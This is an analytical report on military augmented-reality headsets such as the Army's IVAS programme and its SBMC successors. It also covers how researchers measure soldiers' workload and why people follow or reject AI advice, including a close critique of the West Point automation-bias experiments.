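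In recent search experiments with desktop and augmented-reality displays, cues made searching considerably more efficient, while the tendency to miss an uncued, high-priority target appeared only as a trend. Absorbing displays do not always narrow attention. In a flight simulator, pilots whose display drew their route as a tunnel were more likely to notice a change in the weather. But radiologists who use software that marks suspicious spots sometimes stop searching too early, especially when disease is rare. A soldier using a recognition program is in a similar position, since most of what he looks at is harmless.

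NUILab, a research group that tests augmented-reality displays, reports that a map with north at the top cut response times by 8 seconds. In a search for several targets in all directions, a line that guided the user's gaze saved 7.47 seconds. Both figures are for correct guidance, and the group has also tested wrong cues to measure the effect of errors. In the field, a cue can be wrong even if the classifier identifies the target correctly. A headset whose compass is off by 2 degrees draws the marker about 31 metres to one side of a vehicle 900 metres away, and latency can also misplace the marker if the vehicle is moving.

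Chloe Callahan-Flintoft, who studies visual attention at the Army Research Laboratory, says soldiers have to stay on task, for example while searching for a target, without filtering so rigidly that they miss unexpected events. The defence technology outlet C4ISRNET reported her comments, drawing on an Army release.

### How researchers measure workload

Mental workload is the demand a task places on the brain's limited capacity to process information. According to *Into the Wild*, a 2016 study of hand-held and wearable displays in outdoor navigation, people respond wrongly or not at all when the demand exceeds that capacity, and may give up part of the task. A soldier using a headset might, for example, stop watching the surrounding terrain.

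The most widely used questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed in the 1980s. After a task, people rate six sources of workload from 0 to 100. They then compare the sources in pairs and say which of the two contributed more. Six sources make 15 pairs, and the number of times a person chooses a source becomes its weight. The platoon leader's answers might look like this:

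| Source of workload | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Time pressure | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Performance (0 = perfect, 100 = failure) | 50 | 2 | 100 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Frustration | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 15 | 1,000 |

His score is 1,000 / 15, or about 67. Many researchers skip the comparisons and average the six ratings, which here gives 55. Either way, the total can stay nearly the same when the kind of work changes. For example, a headset might make navigation easier but strain the neck. The ratings also come from memory, as SART's do.

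Experimenters can measure a soldier's workload as he navigates by adding a secondary task, such as pressing a button whenever he hears a tone. If he responds more slowly with one display than with another, the first display probably leaves him less spare capacity. But responding to the tones adds to his workload, and under pressure he may ignore them.

Researchers can also give two tasks equal priority and see whether one suffers. *Attentional tunneling in pilots during a visual tracking task* (Groen, 2025) used this design to examine whether aiming with a helmet-mounted display draws a pilot's attention away from flying. Eighteen military pilots in a simulator corrected the roll of an aircraft in cloud while moving their heads to keep a moving target inside a circle on the display. A smaller circle makes aiming harder. If the pilots control the roll less well when the circle is smaller,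 aiming has taken attention from flying.

### The case for putting the display on the soldier

Soldiers already need much of what these displays offer. At night they need an image from a light-amplifying or thermal sensor. They also need to know which way they are facing, where the route goes and, before they fire, where the neighbouring squad is. A shared display shows that squad's position as a symbol, so the platoon leader does not have to ask for it by radio, wait for the reply and plot it on his map. This leaves the radio free for other traffic.

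The U.S. Army argued that one device could improve soldiers' mobility, planning, decision-making and targeting. Elbit Systems of America, a defence manufacturer, similarly says its new headset will reduce the need to shift attention between separate devices (Taylor, 2026, *Soldier Borne Mission Command system to be developed for U.S. Army*).

The laboratory evidence supports part of this case. Correct cues save seconds, and people wearing a head-mounted display don't have to keep looking down at a tablet. But studies found these gains in search tasks in simulated or controlled settings, where nobody wore full combat equipment for three days. The claims that soldiers would make fewer radio calls and locate friendly troops faster are plausible but need to be tested in the field, which the US Army had a chance to do with its own headset.

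### The Integrated Visual Augmentation System

In November 2018 the Army gave Microsoft an agreement worth up to $22 billion over ten years to develop the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), a military headset based on the HoloLens. The Army planned to equip more than 100,000 soldiers with it. IVAS is the largest field test so far of the idea that infantry should see battlefield data in front of their eyes.

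The soldier wore a transparent display with thermal and low-light cameras, along with a computer, a radio and three batteries. The display combined night vision, a compass and the map program Tactical Assault Kit. A wireless link sent the rifle sight's picture to the headset, and the radio passed data between all the soldiers in a company. According to Soldier Systems Daily, this data included the locations of friendly and enemy forces. In August 2022 the Army also demonstrated the technology in its Stryker armoured vehicles.

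The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) observed the trials and reported on them each year. In April 2021 soldiers at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, used a prototype in a 48-hour company mission and in several comparisons with their existing equipment. DOT&E examined how the previous prototype affected navigation and the ability to tell enemy from friendly forces. These measurements are the most relevant to the case for the headset, but DOT&E published the details only in a restricted edition.

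DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)* describes the test of version 1.0 at Fort Bragg in May and June 2022. Soldiers carried out two 72-hour company missions with the headset and one with their current equipment. They also fired live ammunition on three ranges, by day and by night, with each set of equipment. They shot individually from a fixed position on one range, moved in pairs on another, and moved as a squad on the third.

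The infantry company was more successful in its missions with its existing equipment than with IVAS. On the range for pairs, soldiers with IVAS hit fewer targets and took longer to engage them. Most soldiers reported at least one physical symptom, including disorientation, dizziness, eyestrain, headaches, nausea, neck strain and tunnel vision. A restricted report obtained by Bloomberg describes "mission-affecting physical impairments" (Stars and Stripes, 2022). The missions were meant to last 72 hours, but 80% of the soldiers who felt discomfort had symptoms within three hours, according to C4ISRNET's *Microsoft’s ‘mixed reality’ goggles left troops with headaches*.

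Acceptance was low as well. Soldiers preferred their existing night-vision devices and Nett Warrior, a smartphone-like device worn on the chest that shows a map and the positions of friendly troops. They complained that IVAS was bulky, unreliable and hard to shoot with, that its image was poor in low light, and that it limited their peripheral vision. They also said they could not tell friend from foe, although recognising friendly troops was one of the main reasons for having a shared display.

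The test is strong evidence about this version of the headset, because soldiers used it in long missions and alongside the equipment it was supposed to replace. It is much weaker evidence about displays in general. The company already had a chest-mounted digital map, so the test compared two ways of showing data rather than data with no data. The headset also differed from the existing equipment in weight, image quality and reliability, any of which could explain the slower shooting. The "tunnel vision" that soldiers reported was a physical symptom and does not show attentional tunnelling. DOT&E's public account contains no workload scores and no count of unexpected dangers that soldiers missed.

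The comparison is limited because it includes only one mission with current equipment. The public report identifies which equipment did better but not by how much, and it gives a shooting result for only one of the three ranges. DOT&E later wrote that it could not determine the operational effectiveness of version 1.0 because the headset was not representative of the production model. In 2022, Nickolas Guertin, the office's director, recommended improvements before wider use but did not call the headset a failure.

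### What the Army redesigned

Version 1.1 had a better low-light sensor, and version 1.2 had a new shape to address the remaining complaints. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)/Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC)* (2026), the redesign also cut the display's field of view from 70 to 60 degrees. A smaller display can block less of the natural view, so the cut could help with complaints about peripheral vision even though it sounds like the wrong response.

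Nobody tested version 1.2 in a way that would settle the question. DOT&E reported that the 2024 events did not take place under operationally representative conditions. The Army scheduled an operational assessment for April 2025 but cancelled it that month, when it approved the transfer of the contract from Microsoft to Anduril, the company that also led the NGC2 prototype. According to DOT&E's entry for 2025, the Army does not intend to test, produce or field any version of IVAS.

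*Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), by GAO, the auditors of the US Congress, reports that the Army bought almost 10,000 headsets of versions 1.0 and 1.1, which are now obsolete and in storage. The Army never tested version 1.1 in an operational environment, and GAO concludes that version 1.2 did not adequately fix the poor performance in low light or the weight on the helmet. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) puts the estimated cost of the programme at $1.8 billion.

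The Army disputes part of this. Its spokesperson Ellen Lovett told Task & Purpose that more than 400 prototypes of version 1.2 had sufficiently improved the low-light sensor and reliability, but the Army could not afford to mass-produce them. Because the assessment was cancelled, outsiders cannot tell whether she or GAO is right about the sensor. The Army and GAO both accept that the earlier versions were not good enough to issue to soldiers.

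Shephard Media's *IVAS programme has made major progress, says US Army Chief of Staff* reports that by the time work on version 1.2 of the IVAS headset was under way, the Army had held more than 30 test events with over 1,000 soldiers and collected nearly 100,000 hours of user feedback. But the programme had never defined what level of soldier acceptance would be good enough. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Army’s Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022) recommended setting clear measures of acceptance before the next soldier test, and warned that the Army otherwise risked spending up to $21.88 billion on a system that soldiers might not want to use.

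### The competing headsets in late 2026

The successor programme is Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC). Three suppliers are developing prototypes for it: Anduril ($159 million contract), the start-up Rivet ($195 million) and Elbit Systems of America ($120.5 million). Elbit joined in March 2026 and planned to deliver and test prototypes that year, according to Defense Daily's *Army Taps Elbit America To Join SBMC Development Effort*.

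Anduril has built hundreds of headsets for the first phase and tested some with the 75th Ranger Regiment. Defense Daily's *Anduril Details Upgraded Tech For SBMC Phase 2* reports that its next version will have a horizontal field of view almost 70% wider. The company wants to supply hundreds of these for testing from early 2027, and the Army may reduce the number of competitors in 2028. Road to VR's *Anduril Shows a Glimpse of EagleEye’s Wide Field-of-view Night Vision Imaging* reports that Anduril is also developing EagleEye, a family of headsets for which it claims an 84-degree field of view in night vision. A wider view would address one of the complaints of 2022, but Anduril's figure doesn't measure how well soldiers perform.

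Rivet has chosen a lighter design, a pair of militarised smart glasses, and has delivered its first 70 prototypes. Military Times' *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses* (2026) describes the company's longer-term plan, in which a soldier would tell a drone in ordinary language to fly over a hill, look for a target and send back video. Speaking an order may take less attention than typing it, but the soldier would also have to watch the video.

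Former soldiers and analysts at the research organisation RAND worry that a soldier who has to listen to the radio, read graphics and watch his surroundings at once will lose concentration, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Армія США тестує бойові AR-окуляри з підтримкою Gemini і Claude*, an account of reporting by MIT Technology Review. They are predicting the effects of headsets that are still in development, but their prediction fits the laboratory findings on clutter.

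Army Times' *US Army will mothball 10,000 sets of clunky IVAS goggles, report reveals* (2026) notes that Anduril promises "superhero-like abilities" and cites 260,000 hours of soldier input from the IVAS programme. The Army is using its roughly 400 version 1.2 headsets to help design the new system. It issues equipment to brigades for feedback, and GAO reports that the new contractor will conduct the assessments. A photograph in DefenseScoop's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System* shows soldiers of the 10th Mountain Division communicating through a stand-in for the new system in one of the first of these trials, at Camp Beauregard in Louisiana. Such trials can show that a helmet is too heavy or a menu is confusing. To find out whether a headset makes soldiers miss things, testers would also need to place unmarked dangers in the scene and compare how many soldiers notice them with the headset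 and with a map on the chest.

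## When do people follow a machine's advice, and when do they reject it?

The fire-support officer has seen the red symbol at the edge of the wood and has to decide whether to believe it. If the software has mislabelled a farmer's lorry and he calls for artillery without checking the drone video, which would have shown him the mistake, he makes an error of commission, meaning that he follows wrong advice. If the software has missed a real armoured vehicle 200 metres further along and he does not look there because the map shows nothing, he makes an error of omission. Researchers call both errors automation bias. He would make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, if he dismissed a correctly labelled armoured carrier as another lorry and the platoon then crossed the road in front of its gun.

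How often an officer accepts a machine's advice does not show whether he relies on it too much or too little. Accepting 90% of it may be about right if the software is good, or far too much if the software is bad. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a study of how researchers measure reliance on AI, uses a stricter standard, which is that people should be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. To test that, an experimenter has to know what the person thought before the advice came, what the machine advised and what the correct answer was.

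### The cockpit experiments

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka began studying automation bias in the 1990s, when computers were taking over much of the monitoring in airliners. In 1996 they described it as a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing", a shortcut people use instead of checking for themselves. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported that nearly all the pilots in one simulator study shut down an engine after a false fire message.

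Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tested pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, whose instruments appear on computer screens. When the pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they tended to "remember" warning signs they would have expected to see but that had not been there. An operator who tells an investigator why he approved a strike may therefore recall confirming evidence that did not exist.

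*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA from the late 1990s, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates flew a simple computer simulation for a little over an hour. They kept a symbol on a moving target, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever they passed a point on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18.

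On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. The students followed 3.92 of these six wrong instructions on average, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Skitka had told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, because it helped with the 88 events it got right. They responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. A force's average results can therefore improve after it introduces a decision-support system, even while its staff miss things they used to notice. In a second experiment, Skitka compared 48 people working alone with 48 two-person crews and found that having a second person watch the same display made neither type of error less common.

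Students working for course credit had little reason to be careful, so their error rates do not show how often a trained crew errs. The comparison between the two groups is more useful. Both faced the same six unannounced events, so the difference in misses came from having the aid.

### How a person and a machine can do worse than the machine alone

Suppose an operator has to classify 1,000 vehicles as hostile or harmless. Alone, he is right 80% of the time. His software is right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent of his. He judges each vehicle before seeing the software's answer.

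| Operator's first answer | Software's answer | Vehicles | Effect of following the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 720 | None |
| Right | Wrong | 80 | He becomes wrong |
| Wrong | Right | 180 | He becomes right |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | None |

Suppose the human accepts half of the machine's 180 useful corrections and a fifth of its 80 harmful ones. He gains 90 right answers and loses 16, for a total of 800 + 90 − 16 = 874 out of 1,000. The pair's accuracy is therefore 87.4%, compared with 80% for the human alone and 90% for the machine alone.

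If *h* is the operator's accuracy, *m* the machine's, *a* the share of useful corrections he accepts and *b* the share of harmful ones, then

accuracy of the pair = *h* + *a* · *m*(1 − *h*) − *b* · *h*(1 − *m*).

If he always follows the software, he matches its score of 90%. If he could always tell which of the two was right, he would score 98%, missing only the 20 vehicles that both get wrong. If he still accepted a fifth of the harmful corrections, he would have to accept more than 64% of the useful ones to do better than the software. Rejecting good advice accounts for 90 of the pair's 126 errors.

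In the field, the same camouflage net or mud may hide a vehicle from both the operator and the classifier. If both are wrong about 80 vehicles instead of 20, the classifier can correct only 120 of the operator's mistakes, and an operator who accepts advice at the same rates as before identifies 85.6% of vehicles correctly.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest review of such experiments, found the same pattern. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that had tested humans alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than humans alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Its average score was about a quarter of a standard deviation below that of the better partner (Hedges' g = −0.23). Results were worse in decision-making tasks, while MIT Sloan (2024) highlighted the potential of combinations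 in creative work.

Whether people and AI do better together depends a great deal on which is better at the task alone. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) gives the example of spotting fake reviews, where the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and the two together 69%. People were better than the AI at classifying images of birds (81% against 73%), and together they reached 90%. MIT Sloan also lists tasks that humans do better than AI among those where a combination is most likely to succeed. A person who is poor at a task is probably also poor at noticing the machine's mistakes.

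This suggests that the commander at the headquarters adds little by looking at the same blurred image as the classifier. He may add more if he has information the software lacks, such as where the patrol is or what a building is used for. The average also counts all errors equally. If the software's mistakes would lead to strikes on harmless vehicles, while the operator's would mostly lead to missed opportunities, a commander could reasonably prefer the pair's 126 errors to the machine's 100.

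According to the Living Library, the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so they tested older systems. As AI gets better at a task, human intervention may start to lower accuracy on it. The review doesn't establish how a targeting cell would perform, because few of the many kinds of task it covers resemble a decision to use force.

### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

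In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied this question using a military task. They surveyed 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country or to an adversary. After their first answer, they usually received an identification from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether this advice was right or wrong.

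Researchers in one study expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall with knowledge of it. People who know nothing about AI may distrust it, people who know a little may overestimate both the technology and their understanding of it, and experts should know its limits. This is a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners are overconfident. The researchers combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index and estimated how often people changed their answers after advice from the AI. The estimated rate was 20% at the bottom of the index, rose to 25% and fell to 16% at the top.

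The rise is better supported than the fall because few participants had high scores. On an index from 0 to 1, three-quarters scored below about 0.31, and nobody scored above 0.9. The 16% is what the published coefficients predict for a score of 1.0, which no participant reached. At 0.9 they predict about 19%, nearly the same as for people with no background in AI. The unadjusted averages also decline in the upper part of the range, so the curve may well be real, but it is shallow.

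Switching answers also doesn't necessarily show bias, because Horowitz and Kahn counted every change, whether it corrected a mistake or created one. In their appendix, they separately analyzed whether the changes were improvements. Among people who had done poorly in the practice rounds, about 50% of changes were improvements for those with the least AI background, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most. This is more direct evidence that knowledge of AI helps people use it, although people who know more about AI may also differ in other ways.

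People also switched most often when the adviser was described as a human analyst who had "undergone extensive testing and training". When the adviser was described as still in training, they preferred the algorithm. People who had got every practice aircraft right switched for the AI 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who had got none right.

Most participants could barely do the task. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, or 53%, when guessing would give 50%. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow an adviser described as well tested, even if the adviser later turns out to be wrong. A study of the general public can show how attitudes to AI shape reliance, but testing whether expertise protects against bad advice requires participants with some skill.

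### Cadets and civilians

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 took part for a tiny amount of course credit. The researchers compared these cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

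Participants identified each aircraft by the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and the shape of its tail. They practised on five aircraft without a time limit and learned after each whether they were right. They then had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten more. In the five easier rounds, the picture was partly obscured but still contained enough information for a correct answer. In the harder rounds, one feature could be hidden completely.

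The experiment had nine conditions. Eight varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether the adviser had been extensively tested or was still undergoing testing, and whether the advice was right or wrong. In the ninth, the researchers told participants that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood.

The researchers measured automation bias in the easier rounds with an AI adviser, because in those rounds participants could check the advice against the picture.

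| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 | 702 |
| Year of survey | 2025 | 2022 |
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Average AI background (0 to 1) | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Adjusted rate when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as algorithm aversion | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

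The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all these rounds, including those in which the AI was right and nobody could have followed wrong advice. The 8.3% and 18.2% come from a regression on the 870 rounds with wrong advice, adjusted for AI background, trust in AI, practice accuracy, age and sex. On both measures, the cadets' rate of errors of commission was about half the civilians' rate. The 95% confidence intervals of the adjusted rates, 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the civilians, do not overlap.

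The finding rests on only 20 errors by cadets, but the way answers were scored probably doesn't explain it. Wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right. The cadets were better at the task, so they presumably had more chances to be misled. The gap may therefore be wider than the published one if it is measured per chance.

The cadets also paid more attention than the civilians to how well tested the adviser was. Kahn and colleagues report that the cadets switched in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was not, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. The researchers see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The overall switching rates in the paper's text (6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for civilians) are hard to reconcile with those in its descriptive tables (14% and 23%), but the cadets switched much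 less in both.

That interpretation goes too far, because the advice was wrong about half the time whether or not the adviser was described as "extensively tested", so the description was no guide to its accuracy. When there are only two possible answers, advice that is right half the time is no better than guessing. Participants would have done best to ignore all of it, but they could not have known this. The cadets responded sensibly to a claim about testing, but a staff officer who hears the same claim from a manufacturer has to check whether it is true.

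### Did the cadets really reject good advice?

Kahn and colleagues expected cadets to show less algorithm aversion than civilians, but found almost identical rates in the two groups. In both, aversion seemed far more common than automation bias. They concluded that whatever makes cadets less likely to accept bad advice does not make them more willing to accept good advice. They cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as an example of how rejecting a correct machine can be as deadly as trusting a faulty one.

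The trial counts cast doubt on this. The paper describes a filter that keeps only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. Since the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted about half of the first answers, however skilled the participants were. The cadets completed 2,360 rounds, of which half were easier ones, and 44% of all rounds had an AI adviser, which makes about 519 easier rounds with AI advice. The filter should have left about 260 of these, but the paper reports 516. For the civilians, the same calculation gives about 1,580 rounds before filtering, and the paper reports 1,592.

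The totals therefore appear to include rounds in which the participant and the AI agreed from the start. If the researchers counted everyone who did not switch as having rejected the advice, the labels would be as follows.

| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Label | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Algorithm aversion | The participant rejected a useful correction. |
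| Right | Right | Right | Algorithm aversion | The two agreed and both were right. |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct use | The participant accepted a useful correction. |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Automation bias | The participant accepted a harmful correction. |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct rejection | The participant resisted a harmful correction. |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Correct rejection | The two agreed and both were wrong. |

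The second row probably accounts for most of the supposed aversion. If the advice was right in half of the cadets' 516 rounds, 229 cases of aversion would mean that they rejected 89% of all correct advice. Much more likely, most of them already had the right answer and saw no reason to change it. If their first answers were right 77% of the time, as in practice, about 199 of the 258 rounds with correct advice needed no correction. They would then have rejected the advice in about 30 of the other 59 rounds, or roughly half. If their first answers were right 85% of the time, they would have rejected it in only about a quarter of the rounds where they needed it.

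This estimate varies too much to replace the published figure, but it shows that 44.4% and 45.1% cannot be used as rates of algorithm aversion and that the two groups may differ after all. The claim that people reject good advice much more often than they accept bad advice fails for the same reason. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer, but someone whose first answer already matched the AI's advice has not rejected anything. In the appendix to the earlier study, Horowitz and Kahn avoided this problem by counting a correction as useful only if the first answer had been wrong. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of decision support in industry, notes that more recent research considers whether the user's own decision was correct as well as whether the AI was. The researchers could recalculate the rates this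 way with the trial data.

The difference in errors of commission remains after this check, but its cause has not been established. Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may explain it, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The experiment did not compare trained with untrained cadets, and the cadets differed from the civilians in more than training. The cadets all attended West Point, a selective American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. Of the cadets, 59% had a background in science or engineering, compared with 36% of the civilians.

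The two surveys were also three years apart, and chatbots became everyday tools in the meantime. The researchers argue that the aircraft task does not depend on technical knowledge and that the average person's understanding of AI has changed little. But they acknowledge that some of the cadets' higher AI scores are undoubtedly due to greater exposure since 2022. A survey of civilian students from the same year as the cadet survey would show how much of the gap remains.

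Their argument that cadets are further along the Dunning-Kruger curve is even weaker. The cadets averaged 0.41 on the AI background index, almost exactly at the peak of switching implied by the earlier study's coefficients, about 0.42. The two versions of the index weight their components differently, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but they give no reason to place the cadets well past the peak.

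The experiment could not measure errors of omission, because participants got a second chance to answer only when they received advice. It therefore does not show whether the cadets would notice an aircraft that the software had failed to mark. Defense One (2026) reported that the researchers wanted to test whether the pressures of battle make military personnel trust faulty output, but the experiment could not do that. The cadets sat at a screen for a median of 12 minutes, under no attack and with no lives at risk.

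The advice was also much worse than a usable system would give. A soldier whose software is right 95% of the time may stop checking it. In a 2016 review, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made significantly more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Cadets who resist wrong advice in a short test could still become less careful after a month with a good system.

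### What serving officers say they trust

Surveys of serving officers bring the research closer to the people who will use these systems, but so far they mostly measure opinions. Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed senior officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 and described the survey in *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026). Each officer rated nine versions of an imaginary war in which the US Army uses a new AI-enabled technology. The versions randomly varied the technology's precision, purpose, degree of human control, regulation and other features. The officers rated their trust from 1 to 5, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

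Average trust was 0.70 for technology with the highest precision, 0.62 for the middle level and 0.59 for the lowest. Officers trusted AI more for gathering intelligence (0.68) and for protection (0.66) than for strikes. They also preferred some human control and international rules. One officer wrote of trusting AI more "for operations other than strikes, like humanitarian relief".

These preferences contradict the idea that officers accept whatever a machine proposes, at least in principle. But the gap between the highest and lowest precision is only 0.11, less than half a point on the original five-point scale. The officers also learned how many civilians had died and how much the technology had contributed to the mission, which nobody knows when deciding whether to follow a recommendation. In *Trust but verify*, an earlier Brookings Institution commentary written amid the debate on lethal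 autonomous weapons, Lushenko (2024) reported that service members questioned the merits of human-machine teaming. The answers seem to depend partly on the kind of machine people have in mind.

People's stated trust in AI may also be a poor guide to what they do. In the West Point experiment, participants' attitudes to AI did not help predict who would follow wrong advice. The cadets found AI more exciting than the civilians did and were more likely to see useful applications for it. They were also more worried about its dangers, and more of them disagreed than agreed that it is generally more accurate than humans. An officer who calls for strict human control in a questionnaire could still approve a long list of targets without looking at the images.

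### Time pressure, several advisers and language models

Armies buy decision-support systems partly to save time, so it matters whether people in a hurry rely on them more. The aircraft experiments give only a hint that they do. Participants in the nine-country survey switched about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds had both a shorter time limit and a less complete picture, and either could have made people less sure of themselves.

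*Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) uses a setting closer to a command post. Players of a game act as a commander and make high-level plans, with about 30 seconds for each decision. AI advisers, including DefenseAI and OffenseAI, offer suggestions whose consequences appear later. A player who loses ground must work out whether an adviser was wrong, and which one, before adjusting his trust in either. Afterwards, the researchers asked players whether 30 seconds had been enough and whether the advisers should have explained their suggestions. Because the participants were playing a game, the experiment is better suited to studying how people assign blame than to estimating how often a real staff would err.

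The kind of mistakes a system makes may matter as much as how many it makes. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026) examines this in a simulated task where people use an imperfect aid to keep drones from colliding. A targeting cell faces a similar problem. If only 27% of alerts are right, as in the earlier example of missile launchers among 1,000 vehicles, an officer will soon get used to dismissing them. His doubt is reasonable because any single alert is probably false, but he will also dismiss the alerts for the 18 real launchers.

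Advice from a language model is harder to study than the one-word identifications in the aircraft experiments, which participants could compare with the picture. A language model may write a paragraph that mixes right and wrong claims and gives convincing reasons for them. A staff officer can accept its count of vehicles but reject its guess about where they are going, which leaves the researcher with no single answer to score. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* compares a chat program based on a language model with an ordinary dashboard in industrial tasks. Participants said how willing they would be to rely on each system in later decisions, so the study measures intentions. Researchers running an equivalent test on Maven would have to plant errors in the model's answers and count how many the staff caught.

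Experience alone may not teach soldiers how far to trust a system. The civilians and cadets in the aircraft experiments learned at once whether they had identified a practice aircraft correctly, while an officer who approves a strike on a vehicle may wait weeks to learn what was in it, or never find out. Even ten known results are weak evidence of a system's accuracy. A system that is right only 70% of the time will get at least nine out of ten right in about 15% of runs of ten, and an officer who saw one of those runs could reasonably believe that the system was right 90% of the time.

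## Why does a shared picture not give a shared understanding?

The platoon leader, the fire-support officer and the commander all see the red symbol marking a vehicle at the edge of the wood. Even if each of them trusts it exactly as much as its accuracy deserves, they may understand the situation differently or make the same mistake together. Their jobs require different information, and the symbol does not show the vehicle's purpose. None of them knows exactly what data the software used or what the other two have considered. Because all three look at the output of one system, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right than it appears to be.

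### One symbol, several meanings

The same information has different consequences for different roles. In the National Academies' example, bad weather during an operation that combines several services means delayed flights to an air planner and stranded supply lorries to an army planner. The problem is worse in teams that form for a single mission. Their members often work in different places and on different shifts, so an officer who takes over the map at 20:00 sees all the symbols but has missed the conversations that produced them. Members may also hold different security clearances, and they seldom know each other well enough to judge what a colleague needs.

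Such differences become dangerous when someone assumes that a colleague sees the same thing. The commander may not warn the platoon leader about a minefield because it is on the shared map, but the platoon leader has switched off the minefield layer to make his small screen readable.

People who look at the same symbols with the same layers switched on may still disagree about what the symbols mean. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a monograph for the US Army War College, imagines armoured vehicles in a valley that are too far apart for a defence and too irregularly spaced for an attack. They could be a feint, or they could be protecting air defences or a headquarters. Everyone in the operations centre sees the same positions, which fit all of these explanations.

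Pfaff uses the economists John Kay and Mervyn King's distinction between puzzles and mysteries. A puzzle has a right answer that more data can help to find, while a mystery, such as an enemy's intention, may remain uncertain however much data arrives. Recognition software mainly helps with puzzles, such as identifying a vehicle's type. The vehicle's purpose is often a mystery, so each person who sees the software's results on a map must work out what the enemy intends alone.

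### What each side knows about the other

People who work together also need to know what their partners know and intend. Gary Klein, David Woods, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich made this argument about software in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (2004). They call the relevant shared knowledge, beliefs and assumptions "common ground". Partners must also be able to predict and redirect each other, which is difficult if one cannot explain what it is doing or recognise that the other is confused.

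In a related 2005 chapter, Klein and colleagues describe how common ground typically fails. One person wrongly believes that a second has a piece of information. The second does not know there is anything to ask about, so he asks nothing, and the first concludes from this that he has the information.

Software can take the second person's place in this sequence. Suppose the commander assumes the program recommending a strike has checked for friendly patrols. The program has no data on patrols, so it displays no warning, and the commander takes the lack of a warning to mean the area is clear. A human assistant might have asked where the patrol was, but the program will prompt for its location only if its developers included such a check.

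Pfaff writes that many language models used in planning tools cannot do geographical calculations, so they guess when asked how fast a unit can cross certain terrain. Developers can connect a model to a program that does the calculation, but a staff officer who receives a travel time of four hours still needs to know whether the program calculated it or the model guessed.

The National Academies note that some researchers have found the theory of common ground hard to apply and lacking in measures, and the committee prefers to use existing measures of shared awareness. Klein and colleagues argued from theory and cases, but almost any accident looks like a failure of common ground in hindsight. A trial could test part of the theory by asking users what data the software has used and what it will do next, then comparing their answers with the software's logs.

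### Three readers of one feed

Suppose three observers judge independently whether a vehicle is hostile, and each is wrong 10% of the time. Their majority is wrong if two of them err or if all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028, or 2.8%.

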